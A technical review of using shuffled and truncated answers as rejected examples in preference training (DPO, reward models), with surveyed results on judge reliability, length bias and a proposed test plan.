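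Eight judge designs, all tried on one GPT-family model, differed in whether the judge also looked for missing content, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. A judge succeeded if it gave the damaged note the lower score, and a tie counted as half a success. The success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

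Results were even worse when the judge saw a single note with no intact version to compare it to, as happens in practice. With the best scoring design, the judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. With designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

A judge this weak could miss a large improvement. Suppose training cuts the true share of incomplete answers from 40% to 20%. If the rates of the best-scoring design carried over, the judge would flag 7.2% of answers before training and 6.9% after, and the builder would conclude that training had done nothing.

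Some of the judges' weakness may come from the settings, which gave them no room to reason before answering, though many real evaluations also run this way to save money. A Gemini model whose reasoning couldn't be switched off did better on single notes but had the same gap, scoring 55% and 68% on omissions and 95% and 96% on other errors. Clinical notes can also leave out facts legitimately, so a doctor wouldn't consider every omission in the test a mistake.

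Judges did better with a list of facts to look for. In the main version, one step extracts the facts from the transcript alone, and another checks whether each fact is in the note. On 131 omission pairs that Fox and colleagues had set aside, this method ranked 79% correctly, compared with 53% to 65% for the best ordinary judge. The method resembles the way they built the benchmark, which may inflate its score, but a simpler version with different prompts reached 80%.

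Even so, the methods they recommend miss most omissions in individual notes. A longer version of the fact-checking pipeline caught 24.6% of them and flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that follows the same procedure, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. They chose both flagging rules after seeing the results. In the example above, the share of notes flagged by the single prompt would drop from 18.5% to 12.3%, which a large enough test could detect.

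They also found it surprisingly hard to cleanly remove every trace of a fact from a note. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the check, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

#### Shuffled, truncated and padded answers

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests a judge on both truncated and shuffled text. The program removes sentences from the end of a good answer or reorders its sentences, at severities of 0.3 and 0.6. It can also change numbers, delete names or pad the answer with repeated sentences. The judge then chooses between the original and the damaged copy twice, once with each of them first.

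The judge, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, chose the original in 81.5% of comparisons in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. It chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Under the published formula, padding adds only one repeated sentence at either severity, so this is a mild test of length bias.

In English, the judge changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. If there were no ties, the figures imply that the judge never preferred the damaged copy in both positions in English or Hindi. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts would then have removed every error in those languages, but left 37% of the English pairs undecided.

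This trial is small, with ten original answers per language, and KC reports no separate results for shuffling or truncation. Some of the judge's choices that were counted as errors may have been reasonable, because the labels assume that every damaged copy is worse.

#### When a truncated answer isn't missing its ending

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used five judges to score two small models that they had trained to coach dental hygiene students. In two versions of one model, 35 of 400 answers hit the limit of 1,536 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol gave these truncated answers an average of 0.807 for completeness, compared with 0.781 for the other 365. This looks at first like a clear failure because, as DeShong and colleagues point out, the truncated answers should have scored lower.

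But nearly all of the truncated answers had already given their feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or made-up text. The limit cut off only this extra text, so a high completeness score may have been correct. The other four judges scored the truncated answers 0.02 to 0.05 lower. These differences may be due to chance, because the comparison has only 35 truncated answers, all from versions of one model, and no confidence intervals. No expert checked the scenarios or the scores.

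The result is more useful as a warning to check whether the model stops. GPT-6.1 Sol's completeness scores did not show that the model often failed to stop, but its relevance scores did, falling from 0.988 to 0.479. The easiest way to find the problem was to count the answers that hit the length limit. There were 24 of 200 in one version and 11 of 200 in the other.

The judges also differed widely in how often they gave full marks for completeness. GPT-6.1 Sol gave them to 31% of all answers, while two of the local judges gave them to about 85%. A builder should therefore use the same judge for every model in a comparison, and choose one that doesn't give most answers full marks.

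### What damaged reasoning shows about scores and likelihood

Researchers can also test scores on reasoning text, because math and logic problems have known answers. A system can write several solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score. If its choices get worse when researchers damage all the solutions before scoring them, the score must have depended on whatever the damage removed.

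Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models. A math model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a reward model with either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters chose among them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks:

| What the reward model saw | 1.5B reward model | 7B reward model |
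|---|---|---|
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.7 |
| Question and last half of the steps | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 |

Removing the last half of the steps eliminated almost all the benefit of selection, but this doesn't show that the reward models can detect unfinished work. The last steps presumably contain the final result, and it is hard to choose a correct solution without it. Xu and colleagues also shortened all the solutions in the same way, so they didn't test whether a complete solution scores higher than its own truncated copy.

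Removing the question barely changed the score, perhaps because a worked solution usually reveals what the problem was. A score that barely depends on the question is a poor measure of completeness, since the question determines what an answer has to include. The researchers never changed the order of the steps. Their "question shuffling" replaced the question with one from another problem.

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) did shuffle the steps, but it selected solutions by the model's own confidence. The confidence measures were the average log-probability per token and two related measures that use the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Three models each wrote ten solutions to every problem in five benchmarks.

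In their table of results, shuffling changed average accuracy from 51.8% to 50.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.0% to 30.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.4% to 34.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. Their text gives different averages with even smaller changes. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more, with Qwen losing almost eight points on one and Phi gaining more than six on another.

They also kept only the beginning of each solution, for one model and one benchmark, and again accuracy stayed about the same. But Qwen already got 95.6% of that benchmark right, so there was little to gain from choosing well. For Phi on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, they give 23.9% as the accuracy of a random choice, and their table shows 21.7% for selection by confidence. Confidence did no better than chance there, so shuffling had no benefit to remove.

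Kim and Kim conclude that these confidence measures mostly reflect fluency and familiar wording, not the logical connection between steps. This seems to conflict with the result of Laban and colleagues, who found that a small language model could usually identify a shuffled article by its lower likelihood. But the two experiments make different comparisons. Here is an invented example with two solutions to one problem:

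| Solution | Average log-probability, intact | Average log-probability, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| B | −0.70 | −0.80 |

Each solution is more likely than its shuffled copy, so the model would pass the shuffle test. The system would choose A whether or not both solutions were shuffled. The shuffled copy of A is also more likely than the intact B, because the difference in wording affects likelihood more than the difference in order does.

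Likelihood can therefore measure order when two texts contain the same words. It isn't a suitable test of whether training made answers more coherent, because the old and new answers will differ in wording, and a trained model would also tend to assign high likelihood to its own phrasing.

One possible remedy is measuring how much the context helps. Kim and Kim score each step with everything before it, score it again on its own, and subtract half of the second score from the first. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. They report a small gain in accuracy, but their table shows slightly lower accuracy than plain confidence on all five benchmarks when the reasoning was intact.

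### A test plan

A reasonable plan would compare at least four models: the starting model, one trained on truncated pairs, one trained on shuffled pairs, and one given ordinary supervised training on only the chosen answers. The supervised model is needed because any further training on good answers might improve order and completeness.

**Ranking tests.** These are cheap and can show which cues a model uses. The test pairs should contain damage that the training rule couldn't have produced:

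| Damage in training | Damage in the test |
|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | One step in the wrong place with all connecting words repaired, a sentence from a similar answer, or a contradiction |
| End of the answer removed | A step missing from the middle, filler in place of a step, or a vague step such as "Then give it what it needs" |

Some incomplete answers should be as long as the complete ones, and others longer. The test also needs incomplete or badly ordered answers that the starting model produced on its own, each paired with a version that someone has corrected with as few changes as possible. It should also include harmless rewrites, to check whether the model rates text lower just because it was edited.

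The same ranking tests should be run on a simple classifier trained on the same pairs but using only surface features, such as the number of tokens, the last character, the first word and the position of "Finally". If the classifier ranks 94% of new pairs correctly and the language model ranks 96%, the language model's score is no evidence that it learned anything about order or completeness.

The most important test is free generation, because users see what the model writes. For each prompt, the builder can use the same kind of list of required content that helped to choose where to cut answers, such as the four steps of repotting. A judge then checks separately for each item, without knowing which model wrote the answer.

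A separate checklist can test order. For repotting a plant, the new pot must be ready and the plant must be out of its old pot before it goes into the new one, and watering comes last. The judge can check each of these requirements only if the answer contains both steps being compared. An answer with a single step can't be out of order, so the builder should report how many order checks were possible as well as how many failed.

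The judge also needs testing. The builder can delete known items from some answers and reword others without removing any content, then measure how often the judge misses a deletion or reports one that isn't there. People should also read a sample of the judge's verdicts.

**Length and stopping.** For each model, the builder should record the average answer length in tokens, the share of answers that hit the token limit, the share that break off mid-sentence, and the amount of text after the last required item. The token limit should be well above the length of any reasonable answer. Some prompts, such as "What does repotting mean?", should need only a sentence, because a model that has learned to cover the prompt should still answer these briefly.

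With 200 prompts and four required items each, there are 800 items to check. If a model covers 80% of them, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, or 2 points for the difference between two models. This assumes the items are independent, but an answer that stops early can lose several at once. Resampling whole prompts, as Fox and colleagues did with consultations, is a safer way to estimate the error. Differences of two or three points will then usually be too small to interpret.

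### Reading the results

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on pairs made by the training rule, near chance on other damage | The model learned to recognize the rule |
| The surface classifier ranks pairs as well as the model | The pairs don't require any knowledge of order or completeness |
| Ranking improves on all kinds of damage, but free answers don't change | The model ranks better without writing better |
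| Answers cover more required items, but the gain vanishes at equal length | The model learned to write more |
| Coverage rises, and one-sentence answers stay short | The model probably learned something about completeness |
| Coverage stays the same, and more answers hit the limit | Training weakened stopping |
| "Finally" is rarely out of place, but steps are in the wrong order as often as before | The model learned connecting words |
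| Order errors fall, but so does the number of possible order checks | The answers contain fewer steps to get wrong |
| The supervised model improves just as much | The rejected answers added nothing |

Suppose the starting model covers 3.2 of the four required items in 150 tokens on average, and the model trained on truncated pairs covers 3.6 in 190. To compare them at equal length, the builder can ask the starting model for longer answers, averaging about 190 tokens. If it then covers 3.6 items too, asking for longer answers would have worked as well as the training. If it covers only 3.3, most of the trained model's gain comes from using the extra words better.

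Cutting the trained model's answers to 150 tokens would make the comparison unfair, because a model that has learned to add the missing last step needs extra words for it, and the cut would remove that step.

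## When to use rule-made negatives and when to use other rejected answers

Damaging a good answer by rule is only one way to get a rejected answer. A builder can also ask a language model to write a worse version, use weaker answers from the model in training, or take an answer to a different prompt. This table compares the four sources:

| Source | Cost | Is the answer really worse? | Does it resemble the model's own errors? | Likely shortcut cues |
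|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by rule | Almost nothing | Usually, if the order is fixed or the missing part is required | Sometimes | Length, the ending, misplaced connecting words |
| Damage by a language model | One model call per pair, plus checks | Usually, if the model makes the requested error | Yes, if the builder requests errors seen in practice | The second model's writing style |
| The model's own weaker answers | Several answers per prompt, plus scoring | Only if the scorer is reliable | Yes | Few, if the chosen answer comes from the same model |
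| An answer to a different prompt | Almost nothing | Nearly always | Rarely | Topic |

The model's own answers contain the most realistic errors, but bad ones can be rare and hard to identify. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares 21 preference datasets built from answers with different reward scores. DPO worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one answer in 44 scores that low. The method also needs a strong reward model, because answers with missing steps won't be selected if the model doesn't score them lower.

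It takes less work to use a sampled answer as the rejected one without checking it, but it is riskier because the answer may be correct. In one pair from *Style-Debiased DPO*, the model was asked about a story whose hero is the last man on Earth. Its answer was factually correct and differed from the chosen one only in style, so plain DPO would have trained the model against it.

*PA-RAG* (2024) gets incomplete answers from a model without cutting any text. The model answers questions from a set of documents. To get a rejected answer, *PA-RAG* removes some of the documents from the prompt and then corrects the citation numbers. For the repotting prompt, a builder could give the model a care sheet without the section on watering. The result should read like a finished answer, which a truncated copy often doesn't. The builder would still have to check that the model didn't add the watering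 step from its own knowledge.

An answer written for a different prompt is easy to reject by topic alone, unless the two prompts are similar. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a language model writes a similar instruction and then a good answer to it, which becomes the bad answer to the original instruction. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly for a bad answer. The judge trained on those answers scored 80.7 on RewardBench, which they considered workable but worse than the similar-instruction method.

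Incomplete answers could also come from narrower questions. A good answer to "How do I get a houseplant out of its pot?" is an incomplete answer to "How do I repot a houseplant?", and it ends naturally. Nobody seems to have tested whether using such answers as rejected answers teaches completeness.

### Truncated answers in preference training

No published experiment seems to have trained a chat model with shuffled answers, or answers lacking inner sentences, as the only rejected ones. For truncated answers, the closest is by Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They wanted to train a model on whole answers without human labels. In the basic form of their loss, one good answer $y_1$ competes with several negatives:

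$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta\rho(y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta\rho(y_j)}}$$

With a single negative ($K = 2$), the loss is the same as the DPO loss. A program makes each truncated negative by cutting the good answer at a random position and adding an end token. The other negatives tested were answers to other prompts, copies of the good answer with 15% of the tokens resampled from the model, and the model's own answers.

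The comparison of negatives used a 3-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the good answers, then trained it for another 200 steps with four negatives per answer. GPT-3.5 then judged the outputs against the dataset's own answers. Truncated negatives worked about as well as answers to other prompts, and both worked slightly better than resampled tokens.

This shows that truncated negatives are usable, but not that they teach completeness. Feng and colleagues measured neither completeness nor length. Random cuts nearly always fall inside a sentence, so the model could mostly have learned not to stop mid-sentence.

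The loss in this comparison also used a ranking of the negatives by similarity to the good answer. With four truncated copies, the longest would presumably rank highest. The model would then learn that a small cut is better than a large one, which it can't learn from an ordinary preference pair, but it would also learn that longer answers are better.

The ranking mattered a lot in their main experiment, which used 11 negatives per answer. The mixture in this table contains three truncated answers, three answers to other prompts and five with resampled tokens. The figures are win rates in percent:

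| Further training | Steps | Without ranking | With ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 200 | 50.5 | – |
| Own answers as negatives | 200 | 56.0 | 64.3 |
| Supervised only | 1,000 | 52.2 | – |
| Mixture of negatives | 1,000 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

The model's own answers look clearly better than the mixture as rejected answers only when the loss includes the ranking. The mixture raised the win rate of GPT-2 XL, an older model, only from 47.1% to 47.6%. Ordinary DPO with unhelpful answers written by GPT-3.5 reached 55.5% on the 3-billion-parameter model, but it used only one negative per answer, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the source of the negatives.

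Other work on shortened text doesn't fill the gap. Qi et al. and Xiao et al. shortened the chosen answers too, and Self-supervised Preference Optimization used shortened answers only for an added classifier.

### How the mix of edits affects a reward model

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model almost entirely on rule-made negatives. The model scores text about images, using a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. The chosen texts are image captions from the web, and the rejected texts are mostly edited copies of those captions. Building about 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core.

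In their set of 15,000 pairs, 65% of the negatives have some words replaced, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. Another 17% end with the last part of another caption, 8% are the whole caption of another image, and 10% are shuffled. The shuffling also drops about 30% of the sentences, so a shuffled caption keeps 69% of the original's words on average. Shuffled captions therefore differ from the originals in order, completeness and length at once, and no model was trained on them alone.

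Training only on replaced words gave 70.7% to 71.3% on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text, compared with 67.9% for the full mixture. The two were about equal on another benchmark. Li and colleagues note that these results don't show which part of the mixture was responsible for the lower score.

Captions of other images worked badly as the only rejected answers. A model trained only on those pairs judged 99% of new pairs of the same kind correctly, but it scored 55.9% on the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench, slightly less than an untrained model (56.3%). With edited copies, it scored 58.2%. Next-sentence prediction in BERT had the same problem, because topic alone was enough to identify the negative.

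The mix of edits also affected what the reward model was good at. Two scoring layers trained on separate groups of edits had almost equal overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. But one layer got 72.0% on detecting invented content and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other got 78.4% and 56.8%. Someone comparing mixtures of shuffled and truncated answers could easily miss such differences by looking only at the overall score.

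Length had an unpredictable effect. Across all pairs, the rejected captions were about 5% shorter than the chosen ones, but on one group of test pairs, scores fell with length for the 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57) and rose for the 8-billion-parameter one (+0.44). The earlier arithmetic on length is therefore a reason to measure length bias in the trained model, but it can't replace that measurement.

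Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on pairs whose two texts had different authors, with human captions as chosen and a model's captions as rejected. The reward model scored 36%, well below chance, and picked captions with more invented objects, presumably because it had learned to tell human captions from the model's.

The model's own errors worked better than edited captions when both texts came from the model. Automatic checks sorted the model's answers into right and wrong ones, which gave 3,462 pairs. When a scoring layer trained on these pairs chose among 16 captions per image, the share of captions that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 points lower than when the model wrote its most likely caption. The layers trained on edited captions did not bring this improvement, although they did better on VL-RewardBench. The gain may be overstated because the same measure of absent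 objects supplied some of the training labels.

### Negatives that the model would never write

In *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that rule-made negatives are safer than a model's own answers. They worked with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. These models tend to repeat earlier words at positions far from the prompt. To discourage this, the researchers inserted repetition by rule into copies of good answers and trained the model for 300 steps to reject the altered copies, a method they call R2FT.

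Their argument compares two risks. One of the model's own answers may be good, and training against it then does harm. A rule-made copy may contain an error that the model would never make, but Seo and colleagues expect the loss to ignore such a copy. Like SimPO, R2FT has no reference model, and the weight of a pair is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right)$$

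If the rejected answer is extremely unlikely, $s$ is close to zero.

The argument doesn't apply well to shuffled answers. In the repotting example, the intact answer starts with a log-probability of −1.00 per token and the shuffled copy with −1.25. With their $\beta$ of 1, the weight is $\sigma(-0.25)$, or 0.44, so the pair would still affect training. The weight would drop to 0.05 only if the rejected answer's tokens were about 19 times less likely on average than the chosen answer's. In DPO, the weight starts at 0.5 no matter how unlikely the rejected answer is.

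False negatives are also more likely with shuffled or truncated text than in R2FT, because pointless repetition is nearly always a fault, while a reordered or shortened answer may be fine.

The results also depended on how the model chose its words when writing. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval for the smaller model, in percent:

| Way of choosing words | Without R2FT | With R2FT |
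|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the whole vocabulary | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| One block of text after another | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| Their own method, which favors positions near finished text | 46.3 | 46.9 |

The same negatives helped greatly in one setting, hurt in another and made little difference in a third, so a builder should test a trained model with the settings its users will get. The claim that rule-made negatives are safer rests on the argument about the loss, because the main results include no model trained with its own answers as negatives.

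### Asking a language model for one defect at a time

A language model can introduce defects that no rule for moving or deleting sentences can, such as a contradiction or a vague step. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a method in which a language model first lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one of these respects, or a weak answer to make it better. The reward model trains on the original and the rewritten version.

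The upward rewrite seems especially useful for completeness. Suppose the model in training leaves out the watering step. A stronger model could add that step and change nothing else, and the original would be the rejected answer. The error would be one the model actually makes, and a person could quickly check the label. But the chosen answer would still be longer, so length would remain a cue.

CROME also includes pairs labeled as ties. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers and put them under an unrelated prompt. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should learn not to prefer one for its length or style. For a margin $m$, the loss for a tie is

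$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. A builder can get the same effect in DPO by including the pair twice, once with each answer as the chosen one. At the start of training the margin is zero and the two copies cancel, so the tie only begins to matter once other pairs have created a preference.

Such ties might help with truncated pairs. Under the prompt "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", the complete repotting answer is no better than the truncated one, and a tie would discourage the model from favoring the complete one just because it is longer. Ties seem like a mistake for shuffled pairs, because the steps are in the wrong order under any prompt and a tie would teach the model that order doesn't matter.

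CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. These figures are for the whole method, which also removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly with confidence, so they don't show how much any single kind of defect contributed.

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) is more skeptical about deliberate errors, citing several studies in which reward models learned the typical differences between edited and original answers and then failed to generalize. CROME's gains show that this doesn't always happen, but it is a risk whenever one model writes all the rejected answers. Varying the direction of the errors should help. For example, the error types in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* include both excessive length and brevity, so the rejected answers are not all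 short or all long.

### Does the quality of the rejected answer matter?

Researchers disagree about how much the rejected answer matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the rejected ones. A larger quality gap between the two answers helps, but mostly because it tends to come with better chosen answers. By contrast, Cho and colleagues found that the rejected answer dominates the loss.

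These findings are compatible, because a loss can fall without the model's answers getting better. Likelihood displacement is an example of this.

Shuffling and truncating widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers only by making the rejected answer worse. If the quality of the chosen answers matters most, a dataset builder with mediocre originals should improve those before working on better ways to damage them. However, that finding is about general performance, and a model could still need particular rejected answers to correct a particular fault.

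Completeness is part of the task in Hossain and Karmaker's (2026) *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*. A model reads two accounts of the same event and must extract every pair of clauses that agree or conflict, and everything that only one account mentions. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct list. The rejected answer was a weaker model's attempt or, if no attempt was suitable, a wrong list of similar length and structure.

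Here are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores combine how many of the correct items it found with how many of its items were correct:

| Training | Agreements | Conflicts | Only in the first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best prompt) | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 |
| Supervised | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 |

Supervised training on the correct lists worked much better than DPO, which made the model worse at finding conflicts. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that pairs differing in only a few items give a weak signal about what to correct. The same could be true of a long answer that lacks only its last step. They didn't compare the two kinds of rejected answers, so the result is stronger evidence about DPO than about where the negatives came from.

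Another approach is to calculate which rejected answers would be ideal. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some researchers want the rejected answer to be much worse than the chosen one, while others want only small differences. It derives an ideal distribution instead. If the chosen answers come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the builder wants to reach a target model $\pi^*$, the rejected answers should follow

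$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

An answer should therefore appear often among the rejected ones if the reference model often writes it and the target model should write it less. Suppose there are only three kinds of repotting answers, with these invented frequencies:

| Answer | Reference model | Target model | Ideal rejected answers, β = 1 | Ideal rejected answers, β = 0.1 |
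|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and in order | 60% | 90% | 20% | 56% |
| Stops before watering | 39% | 9.75% | 78% | 43% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 1% | 0.25% | 2% | 1% |

Incomplete answers should be common among the rejected ones because this model often writes them, while shuffled answers should be rare, even though they are bad, because it hardly ever writes them. Some rejected answers should also be good. The model learns from the difference in frequencies between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answers in this calculation also come from the reference model, so 40% of them are bad.

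When builders make rejected answers by damaging good ones, all the chosen answers are good and all the rejected ones are meant to be bad, so they can't use the formula to decide how many shuffled pairs to include. The formula still supports the more practical advice to choose negatives by looking at what the model gets wrong.

### Choosing negatives for a particular failure

Summarization researchers were already matching negatives to errors before DPO. Annotators for *CLIFF* (2021) found that over 55% of one type of factual error in summaries involved named entities, so the researchers made negatives by swapping a name for another of the same kind from the source. A builder can similarly read a few hundred of the model's own answers, count the faults and choose from this table:

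| Common fault | Rejected answers to try first |
|---|---|
| Answers hit a length limit | None. Raise the limit, and check the training data for cut answers |
| The model stops after the first part of a request | Answers truncated at the end of a sentence, with an end token, plus counter-pairs |
| A step is missing from an otherwise finished answer | The model's own incomplete answers, with the step added in the chosen version. If there are too few, omission negatives of matched length |
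| Steps are in the wrong order | The model's own misordered answers, corrected in the chosen version. If there are too few, shuffled answers with repaired cues |
| The answer contradicts itself or wanders off | Damage written by a language model |
| The answer misses the question | Good answers to similar prompts |
| The answer repeats itself | Repetition inserted by rule |

If disorder is rare, shuffled pairs are probably a waste of effort, since ordinary preference data may already have taught the model enough about order. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries were sensitive to sentence shuffling. But they didn't all learn the same things. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of one kind of Reddit post, the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the padded version higher about 66%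 of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion about 26%. A builder should test their own model instead of relying on results for another one.

No published study seems to establish the best share of damaged answers, so it makes sense to start small. With 10,000 ordinary preference pairs, a builder might add 500 damaged ones, or about 5% of the total. If the chosen answer is longer in 55% of the ordinary pairs, adding 500 pairs with truncated rejected answers raises that share to 57%, an increase that counter-pairs can easily offset. Besides the models in the test plan, the comparison needs to include a model trained on the 10,000 ordinary pairs alone.

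Measuring an improvement reliably can take many test prompts. Suppose 20% of answers lacked a required step before training and 15% do afterwards. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.7 points, and the result is fairly convincing. If the fault has become clearly less common in the model's own answers, the builder can double the share and test again.

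The builder should stop using rule-made negatives, or go back to a smaller share of them, if the tests described earlier show that the model has become worse at ending its answers, or that it ranks answers better without writing better ones. The same applies if the probability of the chosen answers drops a lot, especially at their end tokens, or if another fault, such as contradictions or irrelevant filler, becomes more common. If supervised training on the same good answers works equally well, the builder can drop the damaged copies and keep the originals.
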